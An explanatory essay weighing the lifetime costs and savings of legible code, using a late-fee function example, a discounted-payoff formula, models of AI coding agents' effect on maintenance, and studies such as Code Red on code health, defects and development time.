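# Does Human-Legible Software Pay for Itself? Maintenance, Debugging and Security over a System's Lifetime

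## What legibility means and what it costs

Software legibility is how easily a competent person can work out what a system does, why it does it, and what a change to it would do. It matters because people change most programs after they are written. They correct errors, adapt the programs to new laws and machines, and add features, often years after the original programmers have moved on, and most of this work begins with reading code. Engineers call the ease of this work maintainability. Legibility is one contributor to it, and automated tests are another.

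Making a system legible takes effort and sometimes makes it run more slowly. The legibility tax is this extra effort plus any lost performance. The claim at issue is that the tax may be negative over a system's lifetime, because people who understand a system find its faults faster, extend it more easily and leave fewer security holes in it, and these savings may exceed the added effort and lost performance. Meir Lehman, who studied how programs change as they age, made an early form of this argument. In a 1980 passage reproduced in *software evolution*, he wrote that any economic assessment of a program "must include total lifetime costs" and not only the cost of building it.

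The question is pressing because AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. Much of this code comes from coding agents, which read, edit and test code over many steps with little supervision. Some engineers argue that people no longer need to read the code. In *AI Has No Wisdom and Neither Will You*, Nedelcu (2026) reports hearing "People no longer read code" and "Code reviews are dead" within a single month, and disagrees with both.

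### One function, written twice

Suppose a company charges a fee on invoices that customers pay late. This function, in the programming language Python, computes the fee:

```python
def f(a, b, c):
    r = 0
    if b > 30:
        if c != 2:
            r = a * 0.015 * ((b - 31) // 30 + 1)
            if r > a * 0.1:
                r = a * 0.1
    return r
```

So does this one:

```python
CHARITY = 2
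GRACE_DAYS = 30
FEE_PERIOD_DAYS = 30
FEE_RATE = 0.015   # for each fee period begun
FEE_CAP = 0.1      # our contracts limit fees to a tenth of the invoice

def late_fee(invoice_total, days_since_invoice, customer_type):
    if days_since_invoice <= GRACE_DAYS:
        return 0
    if customer_type == CHARITY:
        return 0
    days_late = days_since_invoice - GRACE_DAYS
    periods_begun = (days_late - 1) // FEE_PERIOD_DAYS + 1
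    fee = invoice_total * FEE_RATE * periods_begun
    if fee > invoice_total * FEE_CAP:
        fee = invoice_total * FEE_CAP
    return fee
```

Both versions give the same answer for any invoice. If the company extends its grace period from 30 days to 45, a programmer has to change only one number in the long version. The short version has a 30, a 31 and another 30 that might need changing. The first must become 45 and the 31 must become 46, but the last 30 must stay because it is the length of a fee period. If the programmer changes only the first, the function runs without any error message and overcharges some customers.

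The long version has 16 lines of code against 8, but typing them is the smallest part of the extra work. Its author had to find out that the cap comes from the contracts and think of names. A colleague then has to review the result. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 and found that code review took about 5% of their week. (These are self-reports from one company, and only 8% of those invited answered.) Some teams use far more of a second developer's time. Under extreme programming, a method that Kent Beck set out in *Embracing Change with Extreme Programming*, two people at one screen write all the production code. Comments and documents also need upkeep, since a comment that no longer matches the code misleads anyone who trusts it.

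A team that wants its code to be easy to modify may also have to give up some speed. In *Frequently Forgotten Fundamental Facts about Software Engineering*, a 2001 column, Glass warned that attempts to make software more efficient often make it harder to modify. An old example of this trade-off is the choice between assembler, the notation closest to the machine's own instructions, and high-level languages, which people read much more easily. Glass wrote that programs in a high-level language could reach about 90% of assembler's efficiency, though the figure depended heavily on the task. The loss is too small to notice in the late-fee function, but it might be noticeable in code that runs billions of times a day.

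Attempts to make code clearer can also fail. Nedelcu complains that AI tools "simplify" long functions by splitting them into small pieces, so a reader who wants to follow the original function has to read every piece as well.

### Technical debt

Programmers usually describe these trade-offs as debt. The metaphor comes from *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a report on building software for managers of short-term securities. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," Cunningham wrote. A little debt speeds development as long as the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Until then, every minute spent working around not-quite-right code counts as interest. Technical debt has since come to mean any shortcut in a system that saves work now and makes later changes harder. The principal is the work needed to remove the shortcut, and the interest is the extra work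 it causes while it stays. Survey estimates of that extra work range from 23% to 42% of developers' time.

Cunningham's concept of debt was narrower than the modern one and closer to legibility. Code that carried debt could "work fine" and satisfy the customer, but too much of it made the program "unmasterable", so that each programmer came to know only part of it and the product grew inflexible. Cunningham still preferred taking on some debt and repaying it to working out every detail of a program before writing any of it.

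Programmers usually reduce technical debt by refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. Beck's practical criterion is that all the automated tests still run afterwards. To decide where to refactor, programmers look for code smells, patterns that tend to make code harder to understand, such as a very long function or the same logic copied into several places. Commercial tools such as CodeScene automate this search. CodeScene gives each source file a Code Health score from 1 to 10. *Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022) describes the score as a mixture of standard maintainability checks and smells such as the "God Class", a single unit of code that controls too much of the system.

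### How much time goes on understanding code

Clear code could save programmers time because they spend far more of it understanding software than editing it. *Measuring Program Comprehension* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2018) analysed 3,148 working hours from 78 developers on seven projects, recorded by logging software over two weeks at two Chinese outsourcing companies. The developers spent 57.6% of their time on understanding, a figure later writers often round to 60%. They spent 24.0% moving around in code and web pages, and 5.0% editing. Understanding took 63% of the time on products already released and in maintenance, against 54% on products still in development.

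The figure is less certain than it looks. Logging software cannot observe thought, so the researchers counted every pause of between one second and five minutes as comprehension. When they raised the lower limit from half a second to a second and a half, the average fell from 61% to 53%. The logged hours also leave out meetings and long absences. They come to about 40 per person over ten working days, so if these developers worked eight-hour days, comprehension took closer to 30% of their paid time. Developers also spent much of the comprehension time reading web pages and project documents. Reading inside the programming environment, which clearer code would most directly shorten, took 29% of logged time on the maintenance projects and 11% on the new ones.

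The same study offers some evidence on what slows people down. The researchers replayed 200 sessions in which a developer spent more than 20 minutes trying to understand code. In 46% of them the code had few or no comments, in 38% it had meaningless names, and in 32% it had very long classes or functions. One function opened five files with readers named "br1" to "br5", and developers kept scrolling back to see which was which. Because the sample held only long sessions, these percentages don't show how much time better names would have saved, but they do point to the faults that separate the two late-fee functions.

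Other measurements vary widely. One study put the share at 70%, but Xia and colleagues point out that more than 85% of its data came from three doctoral students. An experiment with ten participants found 35%. *Empirical Study of Phased Model of Software Change* (2019) timed 34 code changes and found a median of 50%, though the share varied widely between changes. Glass gave 30% of maintenance time. Nearly all such figures also predate AI assistants, as *Evolving with AI* (2026) notes. The figures support the claim that understanding code is among the largest parts of hands-on programming, and perhaps the largest, but they are too inconsistent to support a precise 60%.

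### How much of the cost is maintenance

The other familiar figure, maintenance's share of lifetime cost, is older and less well supported. Glass gave a range of 40 to 80%, with an average of 60%. Most of that money went on extending old software, with about 60% of maintenance spending going to new capabilities and only 17% to fixing errors.

Koskinen (2015), in *Software Maintenance Costs*, collected the estimates behind such claims. They range from 67% in 1979 to more than 90% in 2000, the year of the latest estimate. The apparent rise means little because some estimates are shares of total software costs, others of staff time, and others of a whole department's budget. Minkiewicz, in *Lessons Learned from the ISBSG Maintenance & Support Dataset*, reports that the figure is generally believed to be 65 to 85%, but that very few studies support this.

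Shape of Code's *Average maintenance/development cost ratio is less than one* (2017) contradicts the belief. Using two sets of data on IBM mainframe software, it estimates that maintaining an average application costs about 0.81 times as much as developing it. The blog attributes the higher figures to survivorship bias. Most applications are retired early, after little maintenance, while a few live long and cost many times their original price, so a survey of the software in use at a given moment finds mainly the long-lived ones. By the same estimate, 51% of the applications under maintenance at any time cost more than five times as much to maintain as to develop. The calculation covers one kind of system and assumes that maintenance costs the same every year, which its author concedes is a weakness. Still, it is based on cost data, which the author says the folklore lacks.

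According to *Information Technology* (2025), a report from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on IT and typically report that about 80% of it goes on operating and maintaining existing IT. That share also covers hardware and daily running, so it is not an estimate of spending on code changes.

### Structure, understandability and understanding

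Testing whether legibility pays for itself requires measuring it, and researchers have measured three different things under much the same name: whether code scores well on structural metrics, whether people can understand it, and whether someone on the team actually does. Evidence about one is often treated as evidence about another.

Structural metrics are numbers that a tool can compute from the code alone. The best known is cyclomatic complexity, which *NRevisit* (2025) defines as the number of independent paths through a program. For simple code, it equals the number of decisions plus one. Both late-fee functions contain three "if" statements, so both score 4. A newer metric, Cognitive Complexity, adds a penalty for decisions nested inside other decisions, so the short version scores 6 and the long one 3. But replacing every name in the long version with a single letter and deleting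 the comments would change neither of its scores.

*An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) tested how well such scores track readers' experience by pooling ten experiments, with 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 human evaluations. Code with higher Cognitive Complexity took people longer to understand (a correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match) and seemed harder to them (−0.29 with ratings of ease). The score had almost no correlation with whether they answered questions about the code correctly (−0.13). A likely reason, which the researchers suggest, is that readers slow down on difficult code until they are sure of it. If that holds outside the laboratory, tangled structure slows readers more reliably than it causes misunderstanding. Older metrics do worse. An earlier study the paper cites tried 121 measures of code, documentation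 and developers' experience, and none captured understandability.

It is easier to predict which of two pieces of code people on average find clearer than to score how understandable one piece is. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025) trained models to do both in *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*. The models often failed to beat simple guessing when scoring single pieces, but beat it in 96.8% of the set-ups when comparing two. Comparisons suit a team that wants to know whether a rewrite made code clearer, but are less help to a manager who wants a grade for the whole system. Nearly all of this research uses fragments of a few dozen lines at most. Levy and Feitelson interviewed experienced developers and architects for *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, and argue that understanding an entire system is a separate activity from understanding code.

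People may not understand code even when they could. One of the datasets that De Silva and colleagues reuse records 440 occasions on which a student or professional read an unfamiliar Java function. The reader claimed to have understood the function in 69% of these readings and answered all three test questions correctly in 17.5%. In just over half of the readings, the reader claimed to understand the function but got at least one question about it wrong.

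Understanding in this last sense belongs to people, who carry a mental model of how the system behaves and take it with them when they leave. One developer told Xia and colleagues that half a team sometimes leaves during maintenance. The code stays the same, but far fewer people can explain it. Conversely, a developer may know a badly written function by heart because they wrote it. Code review has traditionally spread such knowledge, because reviewers have to read their colleagues' code. Osmani (2026) argues in *Comprehension Debt* that AI now produces code faster than people can review it, and that much of it is tidy and passes its tests, so a team can end up running a clean system that none of its members understands.

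## When the extra cost is repaid: the lifetime calculation

Suppose making a system legible takes L extra days of work once, and then saves s days a year after subtracting the time spent keeping comments and documents accurate. The savings continue only while the system is in use and people still need to change it.

A day saved in the future is worth less than a day spent now, for two reasons. The team could have spent the day on something that pays off sooner, so the calculation reduces later savings by a discount rate, r, for each year of waiting. The owner may also scrap the system first, with chance p each year. Together these shrink a saving by a factor q for every year it lies ahead:

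q = (1 − p) / (1 + r)

The first year's saving is then worth s × q, the second year's s × q², and so on. All the years together add up to s × A, where A = q / (1 − q). Legibility pays if

L < s × A

The savings take L / s years to add up to the cost, and A is the longest wait worth accepting.

Suppose that tidying up a billing program takes 20 days and saves 5 days a year, and that r is 10%. If the company has a 10% chance of scrapping the program each year, A is 4.5 and the savings are worth 22.5 days, slightly more than the work took. If the chance is 30%, A is only 1.75 and the savings are worth 8.75 days, so the company recovers less than half of the 20 days. The work breaks even at a 12% chance, which corresponds to an expected life of about eight years.

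Technical debt researchers use a similar rule, that a debt should be repaid if its principal is less than all the interest due over the rest of the software's life. *Identification and Measurement of Technical Debt Requirements in Software Development* (2021), a literature review, traces the rule to a 2012 paper by Seaman and colleagues. Since nobody knows how long the software will last, the review suggests adding up the interest only to a chosen date. This is cautious, because it ignores any later savings. Including a yearly chance that the software is scrapped deals with the same uncertainty without a cut-off.

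### Prototypes and long-lived systems

According to Google's book on software engineering, the expected lifetimes of programs vary by a factor of about 100,000, from scripts that run for minutes to systems such as Google Search that have no foreseeable end. The book accepts that engineers at a young startup may be right to skip work whose benefits come slowly, because the company might not survive to see them. Even a very long lifetime justifies only a limited amount of extra work. At a 10% discount rate A never exceeds 10, so a program certain to run forever would justify at most 50 days of work to save 5 days a year.

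The chance of scrapping also changes with age. Because most applications retire early, a program that has already lasted five years is usually a safer investment than a new one. That gives a startup a reason to write quick code first and clean it up if the product succeeds. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari (2026), in *Strategic Technical Debt*, work out when this is rational. Suppose the clean version of a prototype takes 20 days longer to build, cleaning up the quick version later would take 40 days, and the product has a 30% chance of success. The expected cost of the later clean-up is 12 days, so the quick version wins. But a team whose product fails often reuses parts of it in the next one. If the clean version would save 15 more days at that point, the quick version's expected cost rises by 70% of 15, or 10.5 days. The total is then 22.5 days, and the clean version wins. (These figures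 leave out discounting.)

The argument for quick code fails for shortcuts that can do harm while the prototype is running, such as a security hole or a customer database without backups, and for shortcuts that spoil the experiment, such as leaving out the code that records what users do. The theory predicts a burst of refactoring when a product finds its market, but Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari know of no study that has measured one.

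A long lifetime doesn't justify tidying code that nobody changes. Martin Fowler points out in *Technical Debt* that messy code causes extra work only when someone works on it, so a team can leave messy but stable code alone. It is therefore better to do the calculation separately for each part of a program. Suppose the billing program has ten parts that take 2 days each to tidy, and two of them account for 4 of the 5 days saved each year. Tidying those two takes 4 days and is worthwhile even if the chance of scrapping is 30%. Tidying the other eight would take 16 days and save only 1 day a year, which is never worthwhile.

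### The design payoff line

Martin Fowler made the best-known argument that the wait for the benefits of design is short. His "design stamina hypothesis" compares the total functionality two teams deliver over time. The team that neglects design starts faster but slows as its code becomes harder to change, and the team that invests in design keeps its pace and eventually overtakes it at the "design payoff line". More design therefore helps a product that will keep changing well past that point, but not one that will stop changing before it.

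Fowler's graph has no numbers, and Math Blog objects that it rests on no data. Fowler admits this in *Is High Quality Software Worth the Cost?* (Fowler, 2019), explaining that nobody can measure a software team's output. He instead asked skilled developers he knew where the lines cross, and they told him that poor code slows them down significantly within a few weeks. He concludes that high internal quality lowers the total cost of software, even on small projects.

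The developers' answer doesn't quite support that conclusion, because a team that has slowed down may still be ahead in total. Suppose a careful team delivers 10 features a month, while a careless one delivers 12 a month for two months and 8 a month after that. The careful team doesn't catch up in total until the end of the fourth month. If the slowdown were milder, catching up would take longer.

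There is little direct evidence. In *Design*, a chapter of a book on agile development, James Shore says he knows of no good studies of how the cost of change develops over time, and he offers his own records instead. He built a networked drawing program on video, continually improving its design, and spent 12 hours on the first networking feature, 6½ on the second and 2¾ on the third. The falling times fit the hypothesis that continual design improvement makes later changes easier, but the features were different (the third only cleared the screen), and nobody built the same program carelessly for comparison.

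Teams also find it hard to tell when they have reached the payoff line. In *Breaking Up the Behemoth*, a 2017 newsletter, Metz argues that they notice only after work has slowed. By then the most important code is usually in the worst state, because it has changed the most, and attempts to restructure it often fail. If Metz is right, L grows while a team waits to see whether its product survives. Waiting is still sensible for a prototype, but a team whose product has clearly succeeded should not delay the clean-up for long.

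### What AI does to the example

Coding agents can lower both L and s. They can rename, reorganize and document code cheaply, which lowers L. They may also find their way through tangled code faster than people can, which lowers s because there is less time left to save. The answer depends on which falls further:

| | L (days) | s (days a year) | Savings if p = 10% | Savings if p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
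| Without AI | 20 | 5 | 22.5: pays | 8.75: does not pay |
| AI cuts L to a tenth and s to a half | 2 | 2.5 | 11.25: pays | 4.4: pays |
| AI cuts both to a tenth | 2 | 0.5 | 2.25: pays | 0.9: does not pay |

If the extra cost L and the yearly saving s both fall to a tenth, L / s stays at four years and the decision doesn't change, though less money is at stake. If the cost falls further than the saving, legibility becomes worthwhile even for programs with a short expected life.

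Simon Willison, in *AI should help us produce better code*, is optimistic about L, arguing that shipping worse code with agents is a choice. Developers used to ask whether a slightly cleaner function was worth an extra hour, and Willison points out that agents change such judgments by making the typing much less work. But typing is only a small part of L, and someone still has to check that a clean-up left the program's behavior unchanged and made the code clearer to the people who will work on it. If people do that checking, L may fall by much less than nine-tenths.

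### Shore's maintenance model

The example keeps the amount of code fixed, but agents also add code. Shore's *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* (May 2026) models a codebase that keeps growing. Each month a team spends writing code creates 10 days of maintenance over the following year and 5 days in every year after that. Maintenance includes fixing bugs, cleaning up code and updating dependencies, but not adding features. A new team starts by spending all its time on features. After 31 months it spends more than half its time on maintenance, and after ten years it has only about an eighth left for anything new. The team reaches the halfway mark after 68 months if maintenance takes half as much time, and after 10 months if it takes twice as much.

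Now suppose the team adopts an agent in its fourth year. The agent doubles output, but its code is harder to understand, so the amount of code the team used to write in a month now takes 20 days to maintain in the first year instead of 10. The team now writes twice that amount each month, which adds 2 × 20 = 40 days of maintenance, four times as much as before. Maintaining the old code takes as long as it did before.

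Productivity jumps at first but returns to its starting level after about five months. By then the extra maintenance takes up half of the team's coding time, so working at double speed in the remaining half only matches the original output. Productivity keeps falling after that, to below where it would have been without the agent. If the team then gives up the agent, it loses the extra speed but still has to maintain the code. If the agent's code is as easy to maintain as the team's own, the gain still disappears, but after 19 months. The gain lasts only if maintenance per unit of code falls as fast as output rises.

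Shore imagined the estimates of 50 developers rather than surveying any, so the number of months is only illustrative. He also assumes that a team does all the maintenance its code requires. He says his consulting clients were not quite as badly off as the graph suggests, possibly because they left bugs unfixed, hired more people or started again.

A more important assumption is that the agent speeds up writing but not maintenance. If it also did the maintenance twice as fast, the two effects would cancel and the team would keep its gain. Shore mentions this possibility, but from what he had read, he believed that agents were raising maintenance costs. He gave no measurements, so the model shows that the effect on maintenance matters but not how large it is. *Are You Getting Your Money's Worth from AI?*, Shore's follow-up from September 2026, uses the same kind of model to estimate costs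 in dollars. In its example, AI cuts the cost of a day of new work from $1,678 to $1,059, but the advantage disappears within nine months, and by the tenth year a day costs about twice as much as it would have without AI. In a separate simulation on the blog Irrational Exuberance, tripling the rate at which developers started and tested work hardly changed how much they finished when errors in live systems were the bottleneck.

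Justin Duke, who runs the newsletter company Buttondown, replied to Shore in *Just aim the cannon correctly* (2026), on the blog Applied Cartography. Duke accepts that code is a debt and that maintenance compounds, but rejects the implication that today's agents do more harm than good. He argues that teams get into trouble when they use agents only to add things. When a feature takes an afternoon to build instead of a week, people don't stop to think about whether they want it. Duke suggests scoring the friction in routine work (for example, a point for every ten seconds of waiting for tests and ten for every manual check) and using agents to reduce the score. He spent most of his AI-assisted time in 2026 on such work, including removing dependencies, and reports outsized returns.

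Duke and Shore disagree less than the reply suggests, since Shore also recommends using AI to make maintenance cheaper. Duke's experience shows that a small company can use agents that way, but he gives no figures for the returns. Much of the friction he counts, such as clicks and waiting time, has little to do with how readable the code is.

### If code is disposable

A more radical reply is that nobody will need to maintain code at all. Chad Fowler (not the Fowler of the design stamina hypothesis) argues in *Regenerative Software* that AI has made code so cheap to produce that teams should regenerate it instead of repairing it. Each version of a program would then have a short life. If its chance of being scrapped is 90% a year, A falls to 0.1, and 20 days spent making the code legible would have to save 200 days a year to break even.

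Regenerating code instead of changing it is already good practice for some software. In *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects*, Ayende says he usually doesn't look at the code of one-off programs and finds it easier to regenerate them six months later than to change them. A company that regenerates its billing system, however, has to keep a good deal from the old one. *The Phoenix Primitives* (Chad Fowler, 2026) lists four things to keep: a specification of what the system does, tests that any version must pass, the agreed interfaces with neighbouring systems, and a record of why each version was generated.

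The specification has to be precise. "Charge 1.5% a month on late invoices" leaves open whether a month that has just begun counts, whether charities pay and whether there is a cap. The longer of the two late-fee functions specifies all three. Chad Fowler concedes that a vague specification leads to programs that are wrong in unpredictable ways.

Many tests stop working when the software is rewritten. A test that calls the late-fee function by name fails if the new version has no such function, while one that submits an invoice and checks that the late fee never exceeds a tenth of it works with any version. Chad Fowler (2025), in *Evaluations Are the Real Codebase*, recommends the second kind but admits that such tests are harder to write than the code itself, because most systems depend on rules that nobody has stated. Existing tests also leave some code unchecked. Yang, Lieret and colleagues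 (2026), in *ProgramBench*, measured the tests that developers supply with well-known programs and found that those for the PHP language interpreter ran only 65% of its lines. A rewrite could pass all of those tests and still behave differently from the original in whatever the other 35% handles.

Stored data also stays in use after the program is replaced. The late-fee code identifies a charity by the number 2 in the customer's record. A new version that numbered customer types differently could pass every test on newly created records and then charge late fees to existing charities, whose records still use the old number.

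The hardest thing to preserve in a rewrite is behavior that nobody promised but someone relies on. Engineers at Google call this Hyrum's Law, which says that once an interface has enough users, someone will depend on each of its observable behaviors. Their example is a data structure that doesn't guarantee the order in which it returns its contents. Some programs came to depend on the order anyway, and when certain languages began shuffling it to discourage this, other programs used the shuffling as a source of random numbers. Ayende, in *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, adds that this takes surprisingly few users. Old code has also been through review, testing and real use, and rewritten code has to go through them again before a team can be as confident in it.

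Experiments on rebuilding programs suggest that finding out what the old version did is now the expensive part. Yang and colleagues gave AI agents 200 working programs with their documentation but without their source code, and asked for new programs that behaved the same. None of the models they tested in spring 2026 reproduced any program completely, and the best passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs. In October, *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same tasks and compared ways of spending money on extra agents. A dollar spent on exploring the old program and planning before writing code improved results about 1.6 times as much as a dollar spent on writing or checking the new one. On a smaller set of tasks that came with an outline of the code and its tests, spending on extra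 help with writing improved results more. These agents could run the original program whenever they were unsure, which a team cannot do once it has switched the old system off.

Disposal therefore suits small components with stable, well-described interfaces better than whole systems. In a 2026 talk for IT Revolution, Charity Majors recommends this kind of targeted replacement as a way to keep commitments to users. People still have to understand and change the specification and the tests, so the calculation of L and s applies to them as it did to the code. Ayende doubts that a specification differs much from code, since a complete and unambiguous description of a program is already code.

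## Defects and development speed in well-structured and tangled code

A team can estimate L, the cost of making its code legible, by timing a few clean-ups. The yearly saving, s, is harder to estimate because nobody sees how long the same work would have taken in clearer code. Researchers have studied it indirectly by comparing well-structured and tangled files on how many defects they contain and how long developers take to change them. Most of this evidence comes from scores of code structure, so it applies to legibility only to the extent that good structure makes code easier to understand.

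### The Code Red study

Tornhill and Borg's *Code Red* covers 30,737 source files from 39 commercial codebases in 14 programming languages. The codebases all belonged to customers of CodeScene, whose tool scored each file for Code Health. Files that score 8 or above count as "healthy", those below 4 as "alert", and those in between as "warning". CodeScene's staff chose these cut-offs by manually scoring a library of code examples.

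Tornhill and Borg counted the defects in each file and estimated its development time over 6 to 12 months. They combined data from Jira, where teams log bugs and feature requests as "issues", with data from the version-control system, which stores each saved set of changes as a "commit". They measured time from when a developer marked an issue "In Progress". Suppose that happens on Monday morning, and the developer commits a change to file A on Wednesday morning and a change to files A and B on Thursday morning. File A gets two days for the first commit and one for the second, and file B gets one day. These are elapsed days, including nights, not hours worked.

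| | Healthy | Warning | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of files | 27,352 | 3,035 | 350 |
| Defects per file | 0.25 | 0.94 | 3.70 |
| Average time per issue (days) | 5.4 | 9.7 | 12.2 |
| Time for a file's slowest issue (days, average) | 10.5 | 23.6 | 90.2 |

Alert files had about 15 times as many defects as healthy files. Issues took 124% longer to resolve in alert files than in healthy ones, and even in warning files they took 78% longer. The slowest issue in an alert file took about nine times as long as the slowest in a healthy file. Tornhill and Borg conclude that better code could give a company "twice the development speed".

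### Other explanations for the gap

The comparison does not account for file length. Tangled files tend to be long, and a long file has more room for defects. If the alert files were 15 times as long as the healthy ones, they would have no more defects per line. Tornhill and Borg checked whether size could explain the development times and found only a weak correlation (0.13), but they measured lines added rather than file length, and they report no such check for defects.

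The ninefold gap in the slowest issues is partly due to chance, because a file involved in many issues is more likely to be involved in a very slow one. Alert files had far more bug reports than healthy files, so they were probably involved in more issues overall.

The alert group is also small, at about 1% of the files, and the analysis pools all 39 codebases. If a few slow-moving companies own many of the alert files, their slowness would be mistaken for an effect of the code. Times also vary widely within each group. The averages for alert and healthy files differ by about 7 days, while the standard deviation among healthy files alone is nearly 16 days.

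Every file in a commit is assigned the same development time, even if the developer spent a week on one and a minute on another. This probably hides real differences between healthy and tangled files more than it creates false ones, because a healthy file committed with a tangled one is assigned the same long time. But a central file that is part of every large change will look slow to work on whatever its condition.

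Defects may also cause tangled code, as Tornhill and Borg acknowledge. A file with many bugs gets hurried patches, which tangle it. Or the task itself may be difficult, making its code both complicated and full of errors. Cleaning up such a file would remove only some of its defects.

Finally, Tornhill works for CodeScene, which sells the score and promotes these results to managers in a white paper, *Business impact of code quality*. Tornhill and Borg published their anonymized data, so others can check the calculations, but confidentiality kept them from disclosing how they selected the companies.

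Amit and Feitelson, who have no stake in Code Health, found a similar pattern in *Corrective Commit Probability*. They used the wording of commit messages to estimate how much of the work in 7,557 GitHub projects went on fixing bugs. The share was below 6% in the lowest tenth of projects and at least 39% in the highest tenth. Projects with a lower share tended to have smaller files, fewer code smells and more productive developers. This supports the direction of the *Code Red* results but not their size, and it has a similar weakness, because a high share of bug fixes can also mean a harder task or a team that is good at finding bugs.

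### Do the gains grow at the top of the scale?

Borg, Pruvost and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing, not Diminishing*, added 40 commercial projects, bringing the total to 46,211 files, and replaced the three groups with fitted curves. Three of the four researchers work at CodeScene. On their curves, defects per file fall as the score rises from 1 to 5, level off between 5 and 8, and fall again above 8. Development time falls steadily from a score of 4 upwards.

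Among the worst files the trend in time reverses, and those scoring 1 took less time than those scoring 3. There is little data on these files, but Borg and colleagues suggest that developers may hurry through code that is already very bad. They cite an experiment by Levén and colleagues in which 29 developers extended software that had either a little technical debt or a lot. The developers who started with more debt tended to add more. If that holds in ordinary work, the lifetime calculation omits part of the cost of leaving a file tangled, because s grows as the file gets worse.

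Borg and colleagues then turn the curves into a measure of business value. They assume that a team's output is

v = c × (1 − u)

where c is the team's capacity and u is the fraction of its work that is unplanned. Capacity is inversely proportional to development time, and unplanned work is proportional to defects. In this model the gain from each extra point of Code Health grows once the score passes 8. That contradicts the common intuition that polishing good code brings diminishing returns.

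The growth comes partly from the assumptions. If capacity is proportional to 1 divided by time, cutting an issue from 10 days to 9 raises capacity by 11%, while cutting it from 5 days to 4 raises it by 25%. Equal savings in days would therefore look like increasing returns. The curves also fit loosely. Code Health accounts for 3.8% of the variation in defects between files and 0.6% of the variation in time. (*Code Red* gave a correlation of −0.58 between score and time, which would correspond to about a third of the variation. The difference may arise from averaging files before correlating them.)

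There may still be a real difference in the averages despite the loose fit, but a manager cannot use the score to predict how long work on a particular file will take. Borg and colleagues didn't have file sizes for the combined data, so the main doubt about *Code Red* remains. They offer the value model as a conversation starter and deliberately put no figure on the gain. The model is too weak to justify spending money on raising scores from 9 to 10.

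### File size as a confounder

A confounder is a factor that influences two others and so makes them rise and fall together, even if neither affects the other. In *The confounding effect of class size on the validity of object-oriented metrics*, El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2001) showed that size is a confounder when design metrics are validated on classes, the units that make up an object-oriented program. The effect was strong enough for them to question earlier validation studies that had not allowed for size.

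Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected that a confounder has to come first in the causal order, whereas many design metrics are available before anyone can measure size. If poor design makes files long, and long files are hard to work with, then adjusting for length would hide the harm that poor design does through length. But if files are long because they do a lot, then failing to adjust would attribute the effects of that extra work to poor design. Both are probably true to some extent, so the real effect of structure should lie between the adjusted and unadjusted figures.

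Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues measured both in *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort* (2013). Four companies had each built a web-based information system to the same specification, and a change of platform later meant that all four systems had to be modified. The researchers hired six professional developers from Czech and Polish companies. Each developer carried out the same three tasks on one system and then on a second, while a plug-in recorded the time they spent on every file. Together they modified 298 files.

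The researchers then tested whether 12 kinds of code smell predicted the time spent on a file, after allowing for differences between developers, systems and the two rounds. Several did at first, with the strongest evidence for God Class and for Feature Envy, in which a piece of code works mainly with another class's data. When the researchers also allowed for file size, the estimated effects of these two smells fell by about half, and only that of Feature Envy remained statistically significant. When they also allowed for the number of changes developers saved to the file, no smell predicted extra effort. Adding the smells to file size and number of changes did not improve the model's fit.

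The last adjustment, for the number of changes, may remove part of the effect of tangled code. Sjøberg and colleagues used the number of changes as a sign of how well the work had gone, since a developer whose first attempt fails has to try again. Tangled code may have caused some of those failures. When the analysis adjusted only for file size, nine of the 12 smells were still associated with more effort, but six developers produced too little data to distinguish most of these effects from zero.

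The study also suggests that small files don't guarantee easy maintenance. Two of the systems had about the same total length, but the one with files twice as long took about 17 hours to maintain and the other about 28. Four systems are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits Nedelcu's complaint about splitting code into small pieces. The developers also needed about 40% less time in the second round, although they were working on a different system. Knowing the task seems to have helped them a great deal, whatever the state of the code.

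The systems were small, and these were their first major changes since going into use, so design problems had had little time to build up. Measuring whole files may also hide some effects. Soh, Yamashita and colleagues, in *Do Code Smells Impact the Effort of Different Maintenance Programming Activities?*, reanalysed the same data, looking separately at the effort spent on editing, navigating, reading and searching. Smells affected editing and navigating more than file size did, while file size had more effect on reading and searching. The size of the change affected effort more than smells or file size did.

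Studies of simpler coding rules have found even smaller effects. Tornhill and Borg quote a 2021 study by Lenarduzzi and colleagues, who found no evidence that violating the rules in SonarQube, a widely used code checker, affected the lead time of Jira issues. Lead time runs from the request to the finished work, so it includes time spent in a queue, which could hide an effect on the work itself. SonarQube's rules also concern smaller matters than Code Health does. But *Some SonarQube Issues have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults* (Lenarduzzi, Saarimäki and Taibi, 2019), which covered 33 Java projects, looked at faults and how often code changed, where waiting time is not an issue, and still found only small effects. These results give a team little reason to expect that clearing thousands of rule violations will make its work noticeably faster.

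*Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling*, a 2026 review of 38 studies, concludes that code smells in the overall design are associated with faults more consistently than smells inside single functions. Results for directly measured maintenance effort remain inconsistent once researchers account for confounders.

### Google's panel study

Another way to deal with confounders is to follow the same people over time. *What Improves Developer Productivity at Google?* (Cheng, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2022) used a survey that asked each engineer every nine months how productive they had felt and how satisfied they were with the quality of their project's code. A single survey could mislead, since cheerful people may rate everything highly and skilled engineers may end up on the best projects. Comparing each engineer's second answers with their first removes these fixed differences, along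 with anything that affected everyone equally, such as a company-wide bonus.

The researchers examined 39 factors for 2,139 engineers, from program build times to meetings and changes of manager. Sixteen were linked to changes in self-rated productivity. The threshold was lenient, and about four of the 39 would pass it by chance, but satisfaction with code quality passed easily and had the largest standardized effect of any factor. Complaints about poor or missing documentation showed no link, even though engineers often named documentation as one of their main hindrances. This weakens the case for relying mainly on more documentation to make software legible.

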